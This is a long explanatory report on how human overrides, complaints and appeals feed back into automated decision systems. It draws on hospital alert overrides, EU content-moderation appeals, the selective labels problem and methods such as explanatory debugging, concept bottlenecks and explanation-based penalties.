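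Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether borrowers in flagged districts default more often than borrowers elsewhere with the same income and debt. An analyst can answer that from repayment records. Loan officers who accept the answer may still disagree about whether a lender should hold a neighbourhood's history against one person. More feedback won't settle that, so someone with authority over the lender's policy has to decide.

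## How do overrides, complaints and appeals reach those who maintain the system?

Whoever sets the lender's policy must first learn that the officers object. In hospitals and on online platforms, outsiders can trace objections at least part of the way to the people who can change the system.

### Hospital alerts

Hospital record systems interrupt clinicians with alerts, such as a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. These typically follow simple rules that staff wrote by hand. Clinicians reject most alerts, and the constant interruptions make them pay less attention to the important ones.

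Clinicians who override an alert can often pick a reason from a menu, but many don't. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Nobody selected a reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", so the hospital learned only that a doctor wanted the override. Staff typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

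Even when clinicians give a clear reason for overriding an alert, they may not be objecting to its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* lists the reasons for 742 overrides of an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In 650 of them, the clinician planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These clinicians may have agreed with the advice but received it too early. Other overrides point to a faulty trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

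At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, looked at what clinicians did instead of the reasons they gave. Their data covered 139 alerts, which fired 2,991,823 times in 2019 and 2020. For each firing they had the clinician's response and 2,689 facts from before the alert appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses and the department. Clinicians accepted 12.3% of the alerts. The researchers then worked in four steps:

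1. They trained models to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert. Given one accepted and one rejected alert, the best model rated the accepted one as more likely to be accepted 91.9% of the time.
2. They used three explanation methods to produce if-then rules about when clinicians reject alerts. One example is "if the patient is in a hospice, the clinician is less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert".
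3. They kept a rule only if clinicians had rejected more than 98% of the alerts it covered and it passed several other tests. This left 1,727 suggestions, each of the form "do not fire this alert in this situation".
4. They compared the suggestions with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts, and asked the relevant staff about those that didn't match.

The explanations in this study describe a model of the clinicians. The alert rules were already readable, but the hospital lacked a readable account of when clinicians rejected them.

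The researchers counted 96 suggestions as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had made itself, and staff judged the other 20 to be clinically correct. With all 96 in place, the alerts would have fired 278,807 fewer times, a fall of 9.3%.

Two alerts account for 92% of that fall. One asks staff to confirm that a patient in transit has reached their bed, and the other reminds them to finish reviewing a new patient's medication. Most of the 139 alerts would not have changed, because the helpful suggestions concerned only 18 of them. The study used past data, so it can't show whether fewer alerts would have made clinicians more attentive or patients safer.

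Most of the helpful suggestions repeated earlier changes, but this is less of a weakness because the hospital had often been slow to make those changes. It had made only 62% of the helpful changes by 2021, and its own reviews had missed 22% altogether. Vanderbilt also reviews its alerts unusually thoroughly. It holds monthly meetings about alerts with low acceptance, and in 2020 it spent six months refining alert rules with 28 clinicians. Liu and colleagues expect the method to find more improvements at hospitals that can't afford such reviews.

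People still have to decide what a pattern of overrides means. One suggestion was to turn off pregnancy warnings about certain painkillers on the ward for patients who have just given birth, which the hospital had done in August 2020. Another was to stop a reminder about offering naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, when a patient only needs a refill. The committee had discussed this several times and kept the reminder because of a Tennessee law. A third was to turn off a reminder to record children's weight at one hospital site, but the clinician consulted thought that low acceptance there might mean staff needed more training.

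After a decision to change an alert, staff edit the rule by hand, and the log records the difference the next day. Liu and colleagues don't describe any message to the clinicians whose overrides led to the change. Clinicians might notice that an alert had stopped appearing, but if it kept appearing, they couldn't tell whether the committee had rejected their objection or never heard it.

*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, uses a language model to summarise the comments clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. This could save a committee a lot of reading, but only at hospitals where clinicians write meaningful comments.

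### Content moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users several rights when a platform removes their post or suspends their account. Platforms often do this because a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, has marked the content as forbidden.

Under Article 17, the platform must first send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule that applies, why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database. Brandes took one of these versions from each of 25 platforms, had a language model classify them, and checked its answers. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule.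 The sample is small, and the user's own copy may contain more, but a user who doesn't know why a rule applied will find it hard to contest the decision.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted to the database for the second half of 2025. The statements don't link to the posts, so a researcher can't check whether the stated reasons were right. Trujillo and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their database entries described the same kind of decisions as not fully automated. The platforms' reports and database entries therefore disagree about how often a classifier acted alone.

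The user can then complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. The platform must reply with a reasoned decision, and it may not rely on automation alone to make it. From the start of these rules to February 2026, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. It leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because Google did not report their outcomes.

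These percentages don't measure the classifiers' error rates, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong and many others don't appeal. The reversal rate also depends on how the platform reviews complaints. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%, a range too wide to reflect only how often each platform's original decisions were wrong. YouTube also reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other platform.

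Until now, Meta has learned little more from an appeal on Facebook or Instagram than that the user disagreed. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to fix this binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Reviewers may then be able to tell a user who was joking from one who thinks the rule is unfair. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, points out that Meta apparently automates much of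 its complaint handling too, so the new form may not improve the reviews.

### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses the internal appeal can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21, but the body's decision is not binding. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are eleven certified bodies, all free for users.

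Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin is one of these bodies. It asks the platform for the content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may find for the user by default. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it received 43,000 disputes. Where it could review the content, it overturned 74% of the platforms' decisions, up from 59% in its previous report, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

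The 74% applies to fewer than a third of its decisions. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* breaks them down into nearly 5,000 decisions after a review, about 10,000 defaults for the user, and 1,950 procedural decisions for the platform. If the defaults counted as ordinary wins, users would have won about 81% of the time. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that outside bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platform in the second half of 2025, but does not separate out the defaults. An engineer can learn nothing about the classifier from a default, since nobody outside the platform has looked at the post.

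Appeals Centre Europe sends its decision to both the user and the platform, but the user may never learn whether the platform acted on it. Some platforms do act. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it the following March. But when three civil society groups disputed platforms' decisions to leave up alleged hate speech, the centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions, about two-thirds of them against the platform, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026) also lists the implementation of decisions as one of five problem areas.

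### Do reversals change the classifier?

Restoring a post, like a loan officer's override, doesn't change the model unless the platform also uses the case, for example by adding the post to the classifier's training data as permitted content or by raising the score at which the classifier removes posts. The Commission's totals and the centre's reports count reversals but don't show what platforms did afterwards. A platform could reverse 17.7 million decisions in half a year and make the same mistakes in the next without these figures showing it.

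At least one appeal led to such a change before the DSA existed. In 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nudity. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, took up the appeal and recommended better automated detection of such posts. Meta later improved the system so that it sent some of these posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. An ordinary appeal concerns only the post, but the Board also made a recommendation about the detection system.

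Experimental evidence also suggests that outside review can make platforms more careful. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game, run in 2018 and 2019 by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which platforms decided more accurately when users could take a dispute to an outside body. That body's decision was binding. The complainant paid a fee, and the platform reimbursed it and paid the dispute body only if the complaint succeeded, so platforms saved money by deciding correctly. The result may not carry over to the DSA as it works today, because the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this payment rule rewards quantity over quality. They write from a partnership that brings platforms together, and the platforms pay these fees, but the payment rule does differ from the one in the experiment.

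Large numbers of similar disputes may be more likely to lead to changes in the classifier than any single reversal. The Slovak group digiQ submitted disputes about hate speech, most of it in Slovak, that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it could review. It then passed examples from digiQ and two other groups to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. These disputes are more useful to an engineer than a single restored photo because they point to a language in which the filters may be weak. The Commission began an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 that will cover both kinds of appeal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

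### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even if every objection reaches the right engineer, the data used to judge it can still mislead. In the loan example, an analyst checked the repayment records of borrowers in flagged districts before removing the postcode flag. Those records include only people who got a loan, so the analyst could not tell from them whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives bail and hiring as further examples. A court can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, and an employer can't observe the work of someone it didn't hire.

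Suppose 1,000 people from flagged districts apply for a loan. The lender approves 200 of them despite the flag and refuses the other 800 because of it. It breaks even if 75% of borrowers repay. Here are two possible situations:

| | The flag is a mistake | The flag is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who repay | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 640 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
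| Repayment rate in the lender's records | 95% | 95% |
| Repayment rate if everyone had got a loan | 83% | 59% |

The lender's records are identical whether the flag turns away people who would have been profitable customers as a group or prevents heavy losses. Retraining on the same records doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely someone is to repay given that the lender already thought they were worth a loan, rather than how likely any applicant is to repay.

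Overrides show whether a few of the refused applicants repay, but those few aren't a representative sample. If officers approve 40 of the 800 refused applicants and 38 repay, the lender learns that its officers chose well. The other 760 may be much riskier, because the officers did not choose them.

The most direct remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Out of 100 such loans, about 80 would be repaid in the first situation and about 50 in the second, so the lender could easily tell which situation it was in. In the second situation, however, finding out would result in about 50 defaults.

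*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) proposes a cheaper remedy that uses disagreements between decision-makers. One loan officer may refuse an applicant whom another would approve. In a simple version, the lender randomly assigns 100 files each to a strict officer and a lenient officer. The strict officer approves 50 applicants, of whom 47 repay, and the lenient officer approves 70, of whom 61 repay. If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one does, the 20 extra loans produced 14 extra repayments. The lender can therefore estimate a 70% repayment rate for people whom only the strict officer would refuse. The method gives no information about the 30% whom both would refuse, and it fails if officers choose their own files.

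The same problem affects hospitals and platforms. If a hospital turns off an alert for hospice patients, clinicians no longer respond to it for those patients, so the log can't show whether a later one needed it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists content moderation as an affected field.

### Overrides as training data

A lender that can't wait for outcomes could train its model on the officers' final decisions instead. These decisions exist for every file, including the refusals, but they contain the officers' mistakes.

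Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and wrong on 100. Officers review them all, override 70 of the wrong outputs, and also override 90 of the right ones:

| | Model's output | Officers override | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 120 |

The officers catch 70% of the model's errors (70 of 100) and wrongly overturn 10% of its correct outputs (90 of 900), so more than half of their overrides are mistakes. A new model that copied the officers perfectly would be 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the old one. The officers' decisions are better training data than the model's outputs only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 70 of the 900 correct outputs, or 7.8%. This limit becomes stricter as the model improves.

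It also matters whether the officers make the same mistakes. A model trained on enough files may average out many of the 120 wrong decisions if they are scattered at random, but if most of them are refusals of people who moved recently, the model will learn to refuse them too.

Decisions that officers don't override are a problem too. An officer who confirms 400 refusals in a day without opening the files adds 400 examples that only repeat the model's output.

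Vanderbilt's suggestions show the risk, because the model behind them learned from clinicians' responses. Staff in one psychiatric department often didn't accept an alert about patients with suicidal thoughts, so the method suggested turning it off for that department. The clinicians consulted rejected the idea because the department a clinician logs in from has no bearing on whether a suicidal patient needs attention. They saw the pattern as a reason to retrain the staff. A system that automatically turned frequent overrides into rules would have removed a safety check.

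*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' decisions as training labels only where the experts are very confident, and observed outcomes everywhere else. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a similar combination in simulations where people see outcomes only for the cases they choose to investigate, as with calls to a child protection hotline. The combination did best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. The method is limited because experts who share a prejudice also agree with each other. If every officer distrusts flagged districts, for example, their agreement would look like reliable evidence.

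### What the NIST framework asks for

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Several of its provisions concern feedback, and they can serve as a checklist for the two workflows:

| NIST provision | Hospital alerts at Vanderbilt | Platforms under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and use the results in evaluation (Measure 3.3) | Clinicians can override, and the hospital reviews acceptance rates every month | Users can appeal twice, and platforms publish how many appeals succeed |
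| Plan for appeal, override and the management of changes after release (Manage 4.1) | A clinician's override takes effect at once, and a log records every change to an alert | Platforms may ignore the outside body's decision |
| Regularly build "adjudicated feedback" into the system's design (Govern 5.2) | Committees and clinicians judge proposed changes before staff edit the rules | The published figures stop at the reversal |
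| Tell the people affected about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3) | Liu and colleagues describe no reply to clinicians | Users get a decision, but may not learn whether the platform carried it out |

For a lender that wants to learn from its officers, the most important word is "adjudicated", which means that someone has judged whether the feedback is right before it influences the design. Vanderbilt's clinicians did this when they kept the suicide alert. A lender could do it by having a second officer check a sample of overrides and a sample of confirmed decisions, and by training only on the files that pass.

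The provisions give little detail on how to do any of this, so a lender with a comment box and a yearly meeting could argue that it follows them. They set no deadlines and don't require a reply to the person who objected, whereas the DSA requires a reply to internal complaints. They also lack the legal force of the AI Act's monitoring duties.

Measure 3.3 also needs care because it uses appeals to judge the system's quality. A lender could improve its figures by making appeals harder to file, or by giving refused applicants so little information that they don't try. Even if appealing were easy, the figures would leave out every applicant who accepted a wrong refusal and borrowed elsewhere. The lender would have to review uncontested refusals to find those applicants.

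## How does a correction become a change in the model?

Suppose a second officer has checked the objections to the postcode flag and the lender accepts them. Someone still has to turn "the postcode shouldn't count" into a change in how the system decides. The lender could edit the formula by hand, train a new model, or keep the corrected files where the system can look them up. Some of these changes affect one applicant and others everybody, and only whoever built the model can make several of them.

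### Explanatory debugging

The idea of correcting a model through its explanations developed in software for sorting email. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, described a cycle in which the system explains each prediction and the user edits the explanation to show what was wrong. They called this explanatory debugging because a user trying to change a program's behavior is in much the same position as a programmer looking for a bug.

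Their prototype, EluciDebug, filed messages under hockey or baseball. It displayed the words it relied on, with a bar for each word and topic, and users could add words, remove them, or drag the bars up and down. The height of a bar depends on how likely the word is in messages on that topic:

probability of the word = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is how often the word occurs in the messages already filed under the topic. The number p adds imaginary occurrences to that count. It is normally 1, so that a word never gets a probability of zero because it hasn't turned up yet. The user changes p by dragging a bar. Say the system uses 10 words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) occurs once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 2%. If the user raises p to 9 for that word, the probability becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 90), or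 about 9%. Without the bar, the user would have to find and label several more messages that contain the word.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little programming experience half an hour to improve a model that had learned from only ten messages. Forty could edit the words, and the other 37 could only label messages. Those who could edit words built better models, which scored 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly filed messages. They also labelled fewer messages, 47 on average against 182 in the other group.

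This advantage depended on the model using a short list of words. When the researchers reran the comparison using every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Correcting reasons therefore seems most useful where labels are scarce. A lender has thousands of old files but few repayment labels for the kind of applicant it refuses, because of the selective labels problem.

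The paper's design principles include letting users undo any change and always honouring their feedback. Always honouring feedback makes sense for email, where the user decides which folder a message belongs in. A lender can't always honour feedback from all its officers, because they may contradict each other. It still needs a way to undo changes, because people sometimes make a model worse.

### Storing the corrected case

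The simplest method is to leave the model unchanged and give it past decisions from similar cases. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes such a system, iRAG, built around a language model whose weights never change. iRAG starts with no stored cases. It saves each case with its final decision, and for each new case it retrieves up to five similar ones and adds them to the language model's prompt.

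A store like this would keep the officer's decision to override the applicant's refusal. When the neighbour with identical figures applied the next day, the system would find that case and could suggest approval. But the officer had also seen that the applicant had a good repayment history. If the stored case leaves this out, a neighbour with a bad repayment history would get the same suggestion.

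Old decisions also go out of date, so iRAG can multiply each record's similarity to the new case by a factor that halves with every 500 records added later. After 1,000 more records, a record with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.24 and ranks below a new record with a similarity of 0.75.

Mazzoni and Failla tested this on 2,000 artificial customer-support tickets. In the harder version, 600 of them closely resembled an earlier ticket whose correct answer had since changed. Depending on the settings, iRAG's final answers were wrong on 23% to 27% of these tickets but on only 3% to 5% of the others. Letting old records fade lowered the error rate on the 600 tickets by about 3 to 4 percentage points but raised it by 1 to 2 points on the others. There were more than twice as many of the others, so the total number of errors hardly changed.

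Overall, iRAG made errors on 9.5% to 10.5% of the tickets in this version. Working alone, the simulated staff would have made errors on 17.2%. A simpler system, which also stored decisions but let the language model answer whenever it had enough evidence, made errors on 14.0%. In iRAG, the language model must agree with people's final decisions often enough before it can disagree openly and, later, decide alone. Both systems store decisions, so iRAG's advantage over the simpler one comes from these limits on the model's authority. The advantage disappeared when only 150 of the tickets had changed answers.

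All the participants were simulated. A chief executive who was always right answered every ticket in the first quarter, so the store began with 500 correct precedents. The simulated staff also accepted every correct suggestion from the system and rejected every wrong one, which real reviewers often fail to do. A lender's store would contain its officers' mistakes from the first day, and the system would present those mistakes as precedents.

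### Editing a weight, a rule or a threshold

In the loan formula, setting the postcode weight to 0 raises the refused applicant's score by 0.8, to +0.1. Everyone else in a flagged district gains the same amount, so the lender can work out which past refusals would have been approvals before making the change.

Zero isn't always the right value. A well-known medical model, trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, learned that asthma lowers the risk, although doctors know that asthma raises it. The patients with asthma had probably done well because they received prompt and intensive treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) explains that an expert can repair this kind of model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing the curve that shows how an input affects the risk. With the term at zero, the model no longer treats asthma as protective,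 but it still treats it as harmless. Weld's alternative is to add the missing input, such as whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient, and retrain. The model could then attribute the benefit to the treatment and the danger to the asthma. At the lender, a clean record on earlier debts may be a missing input of this kind.

Most neural networks have no single weight that stands for asthma or a postcode. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a program that lets users edit such networks through a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. The program trains the tree to imitate the network, then converts the user's edited version back into a network. Each test, such as "is the income at least 40?", becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no, with the threshold as an adjustable number. The user can then ask for further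 training, which either adjusts only the thresholds or rearranges the tree as well. The user sets how closely the new tree must resemble their edited version with sliders.

Rudin objects that an imitation may use different inputs from the original. This objection applies to the first tree, even though the trees in the study agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases. It is weaker once the user has edited the tree, because the program then builds the network from the tree.

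The main study had 43 participants from a university, who worked with data sets on income, house prices and heart disease. To create a conflict between what participants knew and what the AI had learned, the researchers trained the AI on one part of each data set and gave participants a guideline rule drawn from another part. One group could only read the AI's rules, another edited rules by hand, and a third used CoExplain.

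| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data the AI first learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | none | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Editing made the AI worse at its old task and better at the one the participants had learned about, though the overall test of the second row was not statistically significant. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on which data resemble future cases, which the researchers could decide when they designed the study but a lender would have to find out. People who had edited the rules were also better at predicting the AI's decisions. For house prices, they were right about 81% to 83% of the time before seeing the explanation, compared with 62% in the group that could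 only read.

In an earlier study with 14 people, which Chen and colleagues used to design CoExplain, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate rule supplied by the researchers. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. There can be good reasons for this preference. A loan officer may accept some lost accuracy to avoid judging people by their address, which is a decision about values, but a student's hunch about cholesterol is a poor reason to overrule medical data. An organisation that offers an editor like CoExplain therefore has to decide whose sense of logic it wants in the model.

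### Correcting a concept

Rules are hard to write for images. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by first predicting concepts that a person would recognise, then using them to predict the output. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the first step wrongly predicts dots in an image of unmarked skin. The user changes the value for "dots" from 1 to 0, and the second step runs again with the corrected value.

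The paper that introduced these models, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), tested such corrections on knee X-rays. Correcting two concepts per image reduced the typical error in the model's grades (the root mean squared error) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The error also depends on which concepts the user corrects. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that, with the same number of corrections, a good method of choosing concepts can make the error more than ten times smaller than the usual method does.

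Even accurate information about concepts can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in which the researchers strengthened every concept that the labels listed as present. This fixed 41.1% of the model's wrong predictions but made 2.7% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%, with 7.5 percentage points gained from the fixes and 2.2 lost to the new errors. On a collection of bird photographs, the same change fixed 60.7% of the wrong predictions but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong.

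Real users correct much less than this. The figures in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) imply that a typical participant changed at least one concept in about 12% of the trials in which the model had detected concepts wrongly, and in under 3% of those in which it had detected them correctly. Participants could evidently tell the difference, but they mostly left the errors uncorrected. Among those who used the correction feature at all, the figures were about 35% and 10%.

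A corrected concept affects only one case. For the next model to learn from the correction, the hospital has to save it as a training label, but saving every edit would be a mistake. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the edits corrected an error. Experts made the others for different reasons, probably to see how the model would react, and they made fewer edits as they became familiar with the model. A form could include a field for marking each edit as a correction or a test.

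The correction also fails if the final prediction barely depends on what the concepts are supposed to mean. This can happen when the network passes extra information about the image through the concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that when a model's concepts matched the relevant evidence more closely, correct edits raised its accuracy more and incorrect edits lowered it more.

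### Adding counterexamples and retraining

A lasting change to an unreadable model usually requires retraining. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, developed a method called CAIPI that turns objections into new training data. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the cases that already have labels.
2. Pick an unlabelled case, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
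3. Predict its label and explain the prediction.
4. Show all of this to a person, who gives the right label and marks any part of the explanation that shouldn't have counted.
5. For each part the person marked, make one or more copies of the case in which that part is different and the label is the same.
6. Add the case and its copies to the training data, retrain, and start again from step 2 until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

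Step 4 depends on which of three situations the person finds. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, there is nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label, and CAIPI treats the explanation as wrong too, without requiring details. In the third situation, which CAIPI was designed to address, the model makes the right prediction for the wrong reasons. Ordinary training can't detect this because the predicted label is correct.

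An applicant from a flagged district earns 30 and owes 20. The score is 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.1. Without the flag it would be −0.3, so the lender would refuse the loan anyway. The officer agrees with the refusal but marks the postcode as a wrong reason for it. CAIPI copies the file, changes the flag from 1 to 0, and labels the copy "refuse" as well. The training data now contain two applicants who differ only in the flag and get the same decision. With enough such pairs, a model gains little from using the flag.

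This method helps less with the applicant whose score is −0.7. The officer thinks the refusal was wrong, so CAIPI records the label "approve" and does not use the remark about the postcode. The next model might fit the new label by giving debt less weight. A lender could avoid this by also adding a copy labelled "approve" with the flag removed.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch in a corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch matched the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the model was right on only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the patch in a random shade, raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. One counterexample per picture doubles the training set, and three quadruple it.

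In this test, a program supplied the corrections and found every patch, whereas people would miss some. Teso and Kersting also showed 17 students an AI whose predictions became correct while its explanations kept highlighting the wrong pixels. Only 12% of the students believed it had learned the right rule, compared with 35% when they saw no explanations. But the researchers had told them the rule beforehand, which made a wrong explanation easy to spot. It would be harder for a loan officer, because nobody can tell them the true rule for who repays.

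Some models hardly respond to counterexamples. In another test, two rules fitted all the training images equally well, and the corrections favoured one of them. A classifier that tends to spread its weight over many inputs kept using both rules, while a similar classifier that tends to use few inputs moved clearly towards the favoured rule.

### Penalising the wrong reason

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss so that a model also pays for using inputs that someone has ruled out:

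L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log(ŷₙₖ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log(ŷₙₖ))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term trains the model to give the right answers. For case n, ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A case adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

The second term encourages the model to rely on the right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked input j as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise, so unmarked inputs add no penalty. The part that begins with ∂ is a gradient, which measures how much the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. Squaring the gradient penalizes a strong influence much more than a weak one, whether the influence is positive or negative.

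The third term adds up the squares of all the model's weights θ. It is a standard way to keep them small and has nothing to do with explanations. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first.

The penalty is easiest to see in the loan model if it applies to the score instead of the log-probabilities. The score changes by −0.8 for each unit of the postcode flag, so a refused applicant whose postcode an officer has marked adds the square of that, 0.64λ, to the loss. The exact term is smaller, about 0.07λ₁ for this applicant if the lender converts scores into probabilities with the usual S-shaped logistic curve. For a borderline applicant with a 50% chance of approval, it is zero because the effects on approval and refusal cancel out. The penalty therefore acts mainly through clear-cut cases.

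Training then has to balance accuracy against the penalty. Suppose that moving the postcode weight w away from −0.8 makes the predictions worse by (w + 0.8)², and that the simplified penalty is λw². The total is lowest at w = −0.8 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the weight shrinks to −0.4, and the applicant's score is −0.3, which is still a refusal. The weight does not shrink to −0.1, which raises the score to 0, until λ reaches 7. A lender that chose a small λ could truthfully report that it had penalised the use of postcodes while still refusing the same people.

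Developers can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-back data, as they usually do for such settings, because those data contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ₁ is far too high, the penalty outweighs the right answers and the model does no better than guessing. They prefer a penalty to deleting the marked inputs because the people who mark them can be wrong.

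In their version of the patch experiment, which used handwritten digits, the patches reduced the model's accuracy on test images from 96% to 55%, and the penalty restored it completely. On a set of small coloured images, they had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to switch the model from one rule to another. When they made sure every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

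Their method can also help people who don't know in advance which reasons are wrong. It trains one model, then trains a second with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first used most, and continues in this way until accuracy drops. An expert can then compare several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. A lender might get one model that relies on the postcode, another on the recent move and a third on neither, and could ask its officers which they would defend to an applicant.

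### The plant disease classifier

The best-known use of this penalty on real scientific data is in a study of sugar beet, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a neural network to tell healthy leaf samples from samples they had infected with a fungus. They used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. The network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task.

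Heatmaps showed that, for infected samples, the network relied on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, and made little use of the spots on the leaf. The gel reflected light differently under infected samples. A plant physiologist examined the explanations and judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network, applying the penalty to its last image-processing layer instead of to individual pixels.

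| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

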